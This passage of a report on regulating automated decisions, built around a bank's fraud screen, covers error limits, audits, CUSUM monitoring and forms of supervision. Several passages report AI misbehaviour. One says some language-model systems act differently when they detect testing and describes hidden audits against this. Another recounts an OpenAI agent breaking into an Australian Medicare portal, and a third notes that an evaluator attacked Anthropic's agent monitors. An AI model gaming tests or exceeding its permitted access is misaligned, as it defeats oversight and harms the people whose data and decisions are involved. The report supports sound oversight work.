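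A target for the override rate would make things worse, because reviewers told by the bank to release at least 5% of holds could simply release 100 payments at random. A high override rate needs investigation too. DLA Piper suggests it may point to a badly calibrated system, an overly complex use, poor training or a confusing interface.

Once the bank has planted enough cases, it should break down the catch rate by reviewer and by hour of the shift. If all reviewers miss the same kind of mistake, the screen is probably not showing them the information they need. If catch rates drop after the fifth hour, reviewers need shorter shifts, and the bank will have to recalculate how many reviewers it needs.

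## Setting a tolerated failure rate and monitoring against it

Planted mistakes show what share of the screen's errors the reviewers catch, but not how often the screen makes errors. The bank has set a 2% limit on that error rate. The limit is useful only if someone can show that the rate is below it and would notice soon enough if the rate rose above it.

### A claim with an expiry date

In *Conformance as a Distribution* (October 2026), John deVadoss proposes that a firm commit to a precise claim about each system it runs. The claim is that a fixed configuration gets less than a given share of cases wrong, under a declared mix of cases. It has a stated confidence level and an expiry date. For the payment screen, the claim might look like this:

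| Part of the claim | Meaning | Payment screen |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact version the claim covers | Model, rules and thresholds as of 1 March |
| Mix of cases | The share of each kind of case | 90% of payments go to known recipients, 10% to new ones |
| Failure threshold | The tolerated failure rate | 2% |
| Approval confidence | How rarely a system at or above the threshold may pass | 97.5%, so at most one time in 40 |
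| Monitoring level | How often monitoring may raise a false alarm | About once a year |
| Expiry | The number of decisions after which the claim lapses | 4.5 million payments, or 90 days |
| Fallback | What takes over when the claim ends | Fixed rules and staff review |
| Permitted policies | The ways of running the system that the claim covers | The screen may hold and release payments but not close accounts |

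The fallback takes over if monitoring raises an alarm, the configuration changes or the claim expires.

The mix of cases belongs in the claim because the overall error rate is an average over different kinds of case. Suppose the screen gets 0.5% of payments to known recipients wrong and 5.5% of payments to new ones:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

If new recipients come to account for 30% of payments, the overall rate rises to 2%, even though the screen performs as well as before on each kind of payment.

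The EU AI Act also requires monitoring after release, but deVadoss points out that the Act doesn't specify how confident anyone must be in a system's compliance, or how long that confidence lasts. A closer precedent is the American airworthiness certificate, which remains effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

The proposal comes with mathematical proofs and five simulations that use only synthetic data. deVadoss tested no language model or working system. The simulations show how the rules work under chosen assumptions, but they don't measure how often the problems occur in real firms.

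### Choosing the limit

The definition leaves open why the limit should be 2% and not 1% or 3%. One way to choose is to look at the fallback, which also makes mistakes and costs money. Withdrawing the screen does more good than harm only if:

screen's error rate > fallback's error rate + fallback's extra cost per payment

The cost of extra staff work is expressed as a fraction of the average harm from a wrong decision. Suppose that harm is £100, the fixed rules get 1.5% of payments wrong, and the extra staff work they require costs 50p per payment. The 50p is 0.5% of £100, so the automated system breaks even at an error rate of 1.5% + 0.5%, or 2%.

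This condition follows from a simulation result that deVadoss uses to criticise incident counts. The simulated system made 2,000 decisions, and its error rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through. A monitor detected the jump after another 55 decisions on average and switched to a fallback with a 1% error rate, which reduced the average number of failures from 220 to 41.

Whether the switch was worthwhile depended on how much loss each fallback decision caused. If it caused 15% as much as a failure, the total loss fell from 220 to 182. At 20%, the total rose from 220 to 229. A regulator who counted only incidents would have seen the same improvement in both cases, so incident reports should also include how many decisions the fallback handled and how much loss they caused.

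The regulator shouldn't leave this calculation to the bank, because customers suffer most of the harm from wrong decisions while the bank pays for the fallback. If the bank puts the cost of a wrong decision at £20, roughly what it costs to answer a complaint, the same 50p is 2.5% of that and the limit rises to 4%.

A single limit also treats all mistakes as equally bad, as the simulations do. The bank could halve its wrongful holds, let more fraud through and still stay under 2%, even though losing one's savings is much worse than waiting a day for a payment. A separate, lower limit on fraudulent payments that the screen releases would prevent this.

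### The approval test

To approve the screen, an auditor draws payments at random, establishes which ones the screen got wrong, and counts the errors. The screen passes if so few errors would be unlikely at the limit:

P(this many errors or fewer, if the true rate is 2%) ≤ 2.5%

In a sample of 400 payments, a screen with an error rate at the 2% limit makes eight errors on average. It has a 1.3% probability of making two or fewer errors and a 4.1% probability of making three or fewer. The auditor can therefore accept at most two errors.

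Good systems often fail this test. A screen with a true error rate of 1% makes an average of four errors in 400 payments and passes only 24% of the time. Larger samples reduce this problem. The table again allows six minutes per payment.

| Payments checked | Most errors allowed | Chance that a 1% screen passes | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 | 0 | 16% | 18 |
| 400 | 2 | 24% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 70% | 100 |
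| 2,000 | 27 | 95% | 200 |

A sample of fewer than 183 payments cannot pass, even with no errors. The annual audit of 1,000 payments described earlier would pass with the expected ten errors but fail with twelve.

The 97.5% means that a screen at or above the limit passes at most one time in 40. The chance that an approved screen is below the limit can be lower than 97.5%, because it also depends on how many of the submitted screens are below the limit, and it would be zero if none were.

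### Small groups need large samples

Suppose one group of customers makes 2% of payments, or 1,000 a day. A random sample of 2,000 payments will contain about 40 of theirs. Even if the screen decided all 40 correctly, the auditor could conclude only that the group's error rate is below 8.8%.

To give this group the same test as everyone else, the auditor needs about 2,000 of its payments. A random sample has to contain about 100,000 payments to include that many:

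2,000 ÷ 0.02 = 100,000

At six minutes each, checking them would take 10,000 hours.

The overall test hardly protects such a group. If the screen got 10% of the group's payments wrong and 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be 1.18%, and the screen would pass the 2,000-payment test about 79% of the time. deVadoss found the same problem in a simulation with a 5% limit, where a 400-case audit approved the system 85% of the time even though a group that made up 1% of cases had an error rate of 15%.

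The 100,000 figure applies only if the auditor samples without regard to group. If the bank can identify the group's payments, the auditor can sample 2,000 of them and finish in 200 hours. If the bank can't identify them, as may be the case with ethnicity, the approval should state that it covers the average customer.

The regulator should name the groups before the audit, because a bank that chose them afterwards could pick the ones that did well. Naming them early also guards against critics looking at so many groups that they eventually find one that did badly by chance.

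### Audits that nobody can prepare for

The test is valid only if the screen treats audited payments like any others. That is increasingly doubtful for systems built on language models, some of which behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

deVadoss proposes hiding the audit among live cases. Before the period begins, the auditor chooses at random which payments to check and publishes a code computed from the list. The code doesn't reveal the list, but it would expose any later change to it. Once the outcomes are known, the auditor checks the chosen payments and publishes the list.

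In the simulation, the limit was 5%, the true error rate was 6%, and the audit covered 400 cases. A system that recognised every test case and made 60% fewer errors on those cases passed 74% of the time. If it recognised half the test cases, it passed 9% of the time, and with the secret audit it passed 0.2%.

A fraud model receives only the payment data and probably can't detect whether an auditor has chosen that payment. The bank's staff might find out, and the secret list protects against that too. But the list doesn't help if the bank decides which of the sampled decisions were wrong. Someone independent has to judge them, without revealing which payments are under review while the system can still react.

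The bank's contract with the provider must also allow testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered a law school a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of its product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. US federal agencies must ensure their contracts allow testing, but a private bank has to negotiate for it.

Before a system goes live, there are no real cases to sample, so the auditor has to assemble test cases to match the mix the bank declares. The bank then gains by understating the share of difficult cases. If it claimed that only 5% of payments go to new recipients, the screen's expected error rate in the test would drop from 1% to 0.75%.

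In a simulation of 500 firms, 421 had a true error rate above the limit. When those firms could choose their declared mix freely, their average chance of approval rose from 0.2% to 46%. deVadoss proposes later comparing the declared mix with the real one and charging the firm according to the squared differences. A penalty weight of ten times the value of approval brought the average chance of approval back down to 0.2%.

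Because the penalty grows with the square of the understatement, a small lie draws a much smaller penalty than a large one. The bank's penalty for understating the share of new recipients by five percentage points would be 25 times its penalty for understating it by one point. deVadoss proves that no finite penalty makes every firm completely honest, but a finite penalty can limit how much harm firms hide. A simpler solution is for the bank to let the new screen score live payments for a few weeks without holding any, and sample from those payments.

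### Taking the test again

A claim that expires on a set date and whenever the system changes requires frequent re-approval. If the screen's failure rate is exactly at the 2% limit and it is tested every month, it has up to a 2.5% chance of passing each test and up to a 26% chance of passing at least once in a year (1 − 0.975¹²).

deVadoss simulated 24 successive approvals with a 5% limit. On average, 70% of the versions were acceptable, with an error rate of 2%, and the rest were exactly at the limit. There were three ways of setting the strictness of each test.

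| Strictness of each test | Acceptable versions approved | Runs with at least one wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| The same every time | 94% | 23% |
| The permitted chance of a wrongful approval halves each time | 21% | 1% |
| A budget that grows after a pass and shrinks after a fail | 92% | 34% |

Halving protects the public well but soon makes approval almost impossible. The budget, *α-investing*, limits the proportion of approvals that are wrongful, which deVadoss suggests may be what regulators care about most. In this simulation, however, simply repeating the test did better even on that measure, with 1.6% of approvals wrongful, against 2.7% under α-investing. The budget would be more valuable if most versions were bad, because repeated failures would use it up.

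The problem is also smaller than it looks in the table. The wrongly approved versions there had an error rate of 5%, exactly at the limit, and approving one of those does less damage than approving a much worse one. When the unacceptable versions had an error rate of 8% instead, all three methods rejected nearly all of them.

The bank should worry more about someone retaking the test without changing the screen. Suppose the screen fails with 40 errors in 2,000 payments, and the same version then passes with 27 in another 2,000. The combined total is 67 errors in 4,000 payments, above the 62 the test allows for a sample that size. The auditor should combine the samples unless the bank has changed the screen.

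### How long a worse screen goes unnoticed

Approval shows that the screen was good enough when the auditor checked it. Suppose its error rate later doubles from 1% to 2%, which adds 500 wrong decisions a day. If the bank checks once a year and the change is equally likely to happen on any day, the change goes unnoticed for half a year on average:

182.5 days × 500 = 91,250 extra errors

Quarterly checks reduce this to about 23,000. Both figures assume that the check itself takes no time and always finds the problem.

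To do better, the bank could check 400 random payments every day and raise an alarm on any day with 11 or more errors. It can't repeat the approval test each day, because a good screen fails that test three times out of four. The alarm rule would give about one false alarm a year, but would take 5.5 days on average to detect the doubling because it judges each day separately. For example, nine errors on each of three successive days would not trigger it.

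A *sequential test* keeps the earlier results. The best-known one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

new score = old score + points, but never below 0

Each decision's score is the natural log of how many times likelier its result is at a 2% error rate than at 1%. A wrong decision scores ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693 points, and a correct one scores ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.0102 points. Hospitals often monitor surgeons this way, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*.

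On a typical day at a 1% error rate, four errors add 2.77 points and 396 correct decisions subtract 4.02, so the score stays near zero. At 2%, eight errors add 5.55 points and 392 correct decisions subtract 3.98, so the score rises by about 1.57 points a day until it crosses the alarm threshold.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a simple way to set that threshold. If γ is the average number of observations the bank wants between false alarms, a threshold of ln γ guarantees at least that many. One false alarm a year means γ = 365 × 400 = 146,000, so the threshold is 11.89. The average delay is then approximately:

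delay ≈ ln γ ÷ I

I = 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.00391

I is the average number of points per payment after the change. The delay is about 3,040 payments, or 7.6 days, during which the screen makes about 3,800 extra errors. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that when false alarms are very rare, no other test can be much faster on average in the worst case.

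This threshold is far more cautious than the bank needs. It guarantees no more than one false alarm a year on average, but in this example it would produce one every few centuries. Halme and Koivunen note that finding the exact threshold usually requires simulation. A threshold of about 6 would give roughly one false alarm a year and detect the change in about 3.3 days.

| Method | Average delay in days | Extra wrong decisions |
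|---|---|---|
| Annual check | 182.5 | 91,250 |
| Quarterly check | 45.6 | 22,800 |
| Alarm at 11 errors in a day | 5.5 | 2,750 |
| CUSUM with the guaranteed threshold | 7.6 | 3,800 |
| CUSUM with the tuned threshold | 3.3 | 1,650 |

Most of the benefit comes from checking payments every day, so a bank with no statistician could start with the simple daily rule. Checking 400 payments a day takes about 40 staff hours. If the bank checked 100 a day instead, the tuned test would take about ten days to detect a rise in errors and would let through 4,800 extra errors, which is still far better than a quarterly check.

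The bank has to specify the error rates before and after the change it wants to detect, which Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, call a known drawback of CUSUM. The test above is set to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, and its score drifts upwards only if the true rate exceeds about 1.44%. It might take a very long time to detect a lasting rise to 1.3%. If the bank cares about such small increases, it can run a second, more sensitive test alongside the first.

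Every additional test brings more false alarms. If the bank ran a separate test for each of 20 customer groups, and each test produced one false alarm a year, it would have about 20 false alarms a year. deVadoss would withdraw the system after any alarm, but the bank might reasonably check another 1,000 payments first if the fallback is expensive.

### Sequential tests in hospitals

The Dutch national register of hip implants gives some idea of how these tests work on real data. It has compared hospitals once a year by the share of implants that fail within a year of surgery. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, applied sequential tests to the records of 97 hospitals from 2014 to 2020. Among the hospitals that the annual comparison had flagged in the first three years, a monthly CUSUM using the same one-year outcomes raised the alarm a median of nine months earlier.

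Gomon and colleagues did not know which hospitals really had a problem, so they couldn't tell whether the alarms were right. The nine-month figure also excludes hospitals that one of the two methods missed.

England has used such tests in regulation. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes how Imperial College London has applied CUSUM charts to hospital deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures since 2007. An early alert helped trigger the investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

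The hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, receives every alert. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, examined 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator pursued 154 of them, and in 69% of those the hospitals found care they could improve. In 25%, the hospitals thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. The study did not compare these hospitals with others that had no alert, and a careful review might find something to improve almost anywhere.

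A strict threshold for each chart doesn't guarantee that false alarms are rare overall. Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, but 122 charts at each of 154 hospital trusts could still produce up to 19 false alarms a year, out of about 90 alerts.

In the English system, Imperial College took a median of 15 weeks to write to a hospital after its chart crossed the threshold. If the bank took as long to respond, 500 extra errors a day would add up to 52,500, so reducing the test's own delay from 7.6 days to 3.3 would make little difference.

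### Outcomes that arrive late

The calculations so far assume that the bank knows within a day whether each sampled decision was wrong. This is roughly true of wrongful holds, but fraud can take weeks to discover.

Suppose all 500 extra daily errors are frauds that the screen releases, and customers report them after 30 days. The tuned test then raises the alarm after about 33 days and almost 17,000 extra errors. A better statistical test could shorten this delay by at most three days. The bank would gain more by phoning the customers in its daily sample to ask whether they made the payment. This would reveal stolen cards and passwords quickly, but a customer who was tricked into paying will usually confirm the payment.

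The Dutch register offers another partial remedy. Its standard measure counts failures within a year of the operation, so nobody knows an operation's result until that year is over. Gomon and colleagues also tried tests that counted each failure as soon as it happened. These raised the alarm 15 to 17 months before the annual comparison, instead of nine months before. The bank could likewise count each fraud report on the day it arrives and compare the total with the usual number by that stage.

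While they wait for outcomes, many firms monitor the inputs, such as payment sizes, locations and devices. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this approach on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the outcomes. The monitoring detected every change that affected the inputs. It missed the change in which the transactions looked the same but different ones were fraudulent, which no method that uses only inputs could have detected. Fraudsters try to produce this kind of change by making their payments look ordinary.

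Some tools estimate the error rate from the model's own confidence. Solozobov warns that these estimates tend to be too optimistic when fraud patterns change, which is when the bank needs them most.

A change in the inputs may be harmless. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, applied a California income-prediction model to two places whose populations differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

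Cao therefore uses inputs only to decide when to check more outcomes, and raises an alarm based only on the outcomes. This can help detect a change sooner when checks are rare. If an employer receives 200 applications a month and checks one in every 100, a change just after one check goes unseen for two weeks. The payment bank checks one payment in 125, so it waits less than four minutes for the next check.

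The drawback is that this method can require a lot of extra checking. In Cao's experiments, it needed almost every outcome after a harmless change in the inputs. At the bank, Christmas shopping could mean checking all 50,000 payments a day, so the bank would need a cap on the extra work.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When the bank holds a payment and the customer gives up on it, the bank may never find out whether it was fraudulent. Suppose the bank knows that it wrongly released 250 payments yesterday, or 0.5% of all the payments it screened, but knows nothing about the 2,000 it held. Anywhere from none to all of those holds may have been wrong, so the screen's error rate is somewhere between 0.5% and 4.5%. Checking more released payments will not narrow that range.

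deVadoss cites a general result from earlier work. If an audit never reaches a share ρ of the cases, the loss from choosing wrongly on the remaining evidence can be at least ρ/2 in the worst case. Here ρ is 4%, so the blind spot alone is worth two percentage points, as much as the bank's entire tolerance.

Cases that an audit cannot reach can also prevent an alarm altogether. Cao proves that when such cases exist, a monitor can establish that the error rate is too high only if the errors it can detect exceed the limit by themselves. Suppose a screen handles 50,000 payments a day, wrongly releasing 900 and wrongly holding 600. Its error rate is 3%, but if nobody checks the holds, the monitor can detect only 1.8%. If the limit is between those two rates, the screen exceeds it, but the monitor has no valid reason to raise the alarm.

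For payments, the remedy is to investigate a random sample of held payments, including those that customers abandoned. Lenders have a harder problem, because nobody can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly have rejected. It would lose money on some of them but learn whether its cut-off is too strict.

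The bank could do the same with small suspicious payments if it refunded any customer who lost money. Releasing 20 held payments a day, chosen at random and each under £100, would cost at most £2,000 a day. Random releases are much harder to justify when a refund can't undo the harm.

### Systems that change the cases they face

The declared mix of cases may not last, partly because people respond to the system. If the bank holds every payment above £10,000 to a new recipient, fraudsters will start sending £9,900. Honest customers whose payments the bank often holds may move to another bank, and the error rate then falls because the customers the bank treated worst have left.

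deVadoss leaves this problem open. Under the proposal, the bank would pay a penalty when the real mix differs from the declared one, even if it declared the mix honestly and the screen itself caused the change. It would be fairer to penalise only a declaration that was wrong when the bank made it, and to require a new approval when the mix has changed a lot since.

A trial on a few customers would not reveal how fraudsters will react. If the bank tries a new version on 1% of payments, most fraudsters will keep adapting to the version that screens the other 99%, so the new version will look better in the trial than after a full launch. The bank should therefore give a newly launched version a short expiry date. If fraudsters have usually found a way around a new rule within six weeks, a 90-day claim is too long.

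## Choosing how closely the regulator watches

When the bank's error count sets off an alarm, only the bank is alerted. The regulator may learn of it weeks later or not at all, depending on what the bank has to report and who reads the reports. The regulator can rely on documents the bank files once a year, place an examiner with the fraud team, or choose something in between.

### Six arrangements

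The arrangements below run roughly from the most distant to the closest.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed self-assessment | How the bank describes its system and controls | Staff time at the bank | The description is flattering or out of date |
| Incident report | A failure that the bank has recognised | Little, until something goes wrong | The report arrives late, or the bank never notices the failure |
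| Regular metrics | Error rates, holds and changes, perhaps monthly | Agreeing on definitions and checking them | An average hides a bad fortnight |
| Live data feed | Each decision, soon after the system makes it | Secure storage, and people to respond | Nobody reads the data |
| Examiner inside the firm | How staff really work, and evidence the firm wouldn't file | Scarce, expensive experts | The examiner gets too close to the firm, or can't publish |
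| AI-assisted supervision | Patterns across many firms | Building and testing the software | False alarms, and blind spots shared with the systems it watches |

A regulator with a closer arrangement still needs the more distant ones. For example, a live feed would show every hold, but the regulator would need the bank's written definition of an error to discover that the bank had stopped counting some wrongful holds as errors.

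### Self-assessments and incident reports

Self-assessments let a small regulator cover thousands of firms, and they commit each firm to a statement that the regulator can later test. But their quality varies. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, of the first year of risk assessments under the Online Safety Act. It found that many providers had left out important information about governance or had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

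Ofcom could find those faults by reading the documents, but a wrong assessment is much harder to spot when it is complete and well written. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a power to demand underlying data helps only if the regulator already knows what to ask for and from whom. A regulator can address this with little effort by picking one claim at random from each filing and requesting the evidence behind it. If the bank claims that its reviewers catch 95% of wrongful holds, it should be able to produce the planted cases and the results within a day.

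Incident reports let a regulator learn of problems sooner, if the firm notices the incident. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had first failed to get non-public data from another agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

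The prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months later.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team finds and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Total | | 92 |

A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the 92-day delay by 26 days, or slightly more if OpenAI found the breach before 12 August. More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew of the breach. The evidence had existed since June, but nobody looked at it until OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs after a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

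Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation for the 29-day delay that followed, which is that the company wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A reporting rule can prevent this kind of delay by requiring a short notice first and a full report later.

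The government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and Services Australia then took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for using a general mailbox, but a regulator that wants prompt reports also has to tell firms where to send them and have someone on duty to read them.

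Australia was the victim in this case, not OpenAI's regulator, and the agent wasn't making decisions about customers. But the same delays would be harmful at the bank. If the payment screen's error rate doubled and nobody with authority knew for 92 days, the screen would make 46,000 extra wrong decisions.

Incident reports also do not show a regulator how a system normally operates, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a reported failure is a rare accident or the most serious of many recent failures.

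### Metrics and live data

Regular metrics provide that view. The bank might report its error rate, number of holds, reviewers' catch rate and configuration changes every month. The main weakness is that a monthly average can obscure a sudden change. Suppose the error rate jumps from 1% to 3% halfway through a 30-day month, and each return is due two weeks after the month ends. The first return shows an average of 2%, which is within the tolerance. An attentive supervisor would ask why the rate had doubled, but one who only compared it with the tolerance would wait for the next return. That arrives 59 days after the jump, by which time the screen has made 59,000 extra errors.

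A live feed removes the wait but produces far more data than people can read. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in a June 2026 speech that the regulator draws on a billion rows of data a day to monitor wholesale markets (PYMNTS, *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, 2026). A person reading one row per second would need almost 32 years to read one day's data. Knight Capital's staff missed 97 warning emails, so there is little reason to expect a supervisor to find one important row among a billion.

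The feed may not contain the information the regulator needs anyway. It shows that the bank held a payment, but not whether the hold was a mistake. It also gives the regulator a second copy of customers' medical bills and political donations, which thieves could steal. And if something goes wrong, the bank may argue that the regulator saw everything and didn't object.

A much smaller feed would avoid most of this. Each morning, the bank could send the number of payments it checked the day before, the number of errors it found, the total number of holds, and its configuration code. With these, the regulator could run its own cumulative test for a rising error rate and see at once when the model had changed. It would still have to audit how the bank chooses which payments to check and decides what counts as an error.

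According to Albu, the FCA plans to keep reviewing the services that firms provide through AI agents and to track how those services change. That could mean anything from an annual questionnaire to a live feed. But unless firms have to report configuration changes, the FCA will struggle to know which version of a service it is assessing.

### Examiners inside the firm

Nuclear plants in the United States have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. AI companies have recently begun trying something similar voluntarily. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic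 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

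An insider can learn things that a filed report leaves out, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR was able to read the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, the central estimate was just below two, and a higher true figure was considered plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but a regulator with only that statement could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

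METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Insiders can test controls as well as read about them. In earlier work, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

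This kind of access takes a lot of skilled labour. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of the speed-up took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks for one subject at one company. If the FCA did the same each year at 1% of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it regulates, it would need about 210 full-time examiners. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

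Confidentiality limits how much anyone besides the assessor learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

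Some secrecy is reasonable, because fraudsters would know how to stay just below each limit if an examiner published the payment screen's exact rules. The regulator should therefore see everything, and the public should get the conclusions and a list of what the examiner left out. METR's table is a good model for that list because it at least lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

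The harder problem is *capture*, in which an examiner comes to share the firm's interests. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

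METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work also relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the process. One result was a "silent exit option" for participating companies.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold is evidence against complete capture. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A company can end voluntary access after an unwelcome report, and an evaluator who knows this may soften the report without meaning to. An examiner with a legal right to be there doesn't need the firm's goodwill to come back next year. The regulator should also choose and pay the examiners at the bank, and move them to another firm every few years. Anthropic notes that embedded evaluation doesn't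 yet have standards for access or reporting, or a settled system of funding.

### Supervisory agents

The Mills Review recommended that the FCA adopt an "agentic supervisory model". Pinsent Masons' *AI-related disruption foreshadowed for UK financial services* describes how the FCA would use AI in authorising firms, supervising them, enforcing rules and monitoring activity in real time. "Supervisory agents" would do some of this work, while human supervisors remained responsible for judgement and decisions. The FCA is already exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to possible market abuse, according to PYMNTS.

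The regulator wants this because it is preparing to supervise about 60,000 businesses for money laundering, on top of the firms it already regulates, and can't hire enough people to read everything they send.

Software could also find problems that no single firm can see. Suppose ten banks use the same provider's fraud model, and an update raises the error rate at each from 1% to 1.3%. If each bank checks 400 payments a day, it would normally find about 28 errors a week and would now find about 36. Even at the old error rate, chance would produce at least that many in about one week in twelve, so a bank might reasonably ignore the rise. A supervisor who combined the ten banks' figures would see weekly errors rise from about 280 to 364, which chance would almost never produce, and would notice the problem within a week.

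The drawbacks resemble those of the bank's own monitoring. If the software raised one false alarm a year for each of the 95,500 firms, human supervisors would have about 260 to investigate every day. They might start approving whatever the agent recommended, as overloaded reviewers do. An agent built on the same model as the systems it supervises may also miss the mistakes they miss. The FCA should therefore plant known faults in its own data and measure how many its agents find before it relies on them to decide which firms need no attention.

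Most firms don't need the closest supervision. A regulator should watch more closely when harm builds up quickly or cannot be undone, and when a firm's earlier reports were wrong. For an employer that screens 200 applicants a month, an annual self-assessment with a random check of the evidence is probably enough. The payment bank should send its four daily figures and report incidents promptly. If an audit found many more errors than those figures suggested, the regulator would have good reason to send in an examiner for a few weeks.

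### Permission in stages

A new system has no record to judge, so the regulator can supervise it closely at first, then less closely as evidence accumulates. Luke Scanlon, a financial technology specialist at Pinsent Masons, suggests matching human oversight to the risk, from approval before each action to a review of exceptions. The same system can move from approval to review as its record grows.

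Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription.
- **Up to the 500th patient:** a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
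- **After that:** a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no mistakes, the record still allows for some. Let p be the system's true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, p, would be 2.95% after 100 patients, at the end of the first stage, and 0.60% after 500, at the end of the second. For n patients, this limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. A single failure would raise the two limits to about 4.7% and 0.9%.

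At the end of the first stage, the failure rate could still be close to 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription, and the physician would see it only afterwards. That is probably acceptable for creams and gels, which a patient can stop using, but it would not be for a drug that can do permanent damage within a day.

The calculation assumes that the physician catches every mistake. If the physician catches only 60%, the limits rise to about 5% and 1%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the system stays the same. If Nolla Health changed the model after the 400th patient, only the last 100 cases would provide much evidence about the new version, and the limit would go back to 3%.

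Rare but serious failures may not appear at all. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of affecting none of the first 500. The weekly samples therefore have to continue indefinitely, and the state also needs reports of harm from patients and pharmacists.

The bank can copy the stages but needs different numbers. The payment screen would reach its 500th decision in about 14 minutes, long before anyone could report a fraud. Each stage should last at least two months, because victims may take 30 days to notice a fraud. The test for each stage must also allow for some errors, because a screen with an acceptable 1% error rate has less than a 1% chance of deciding 500 payments in a row correctly.

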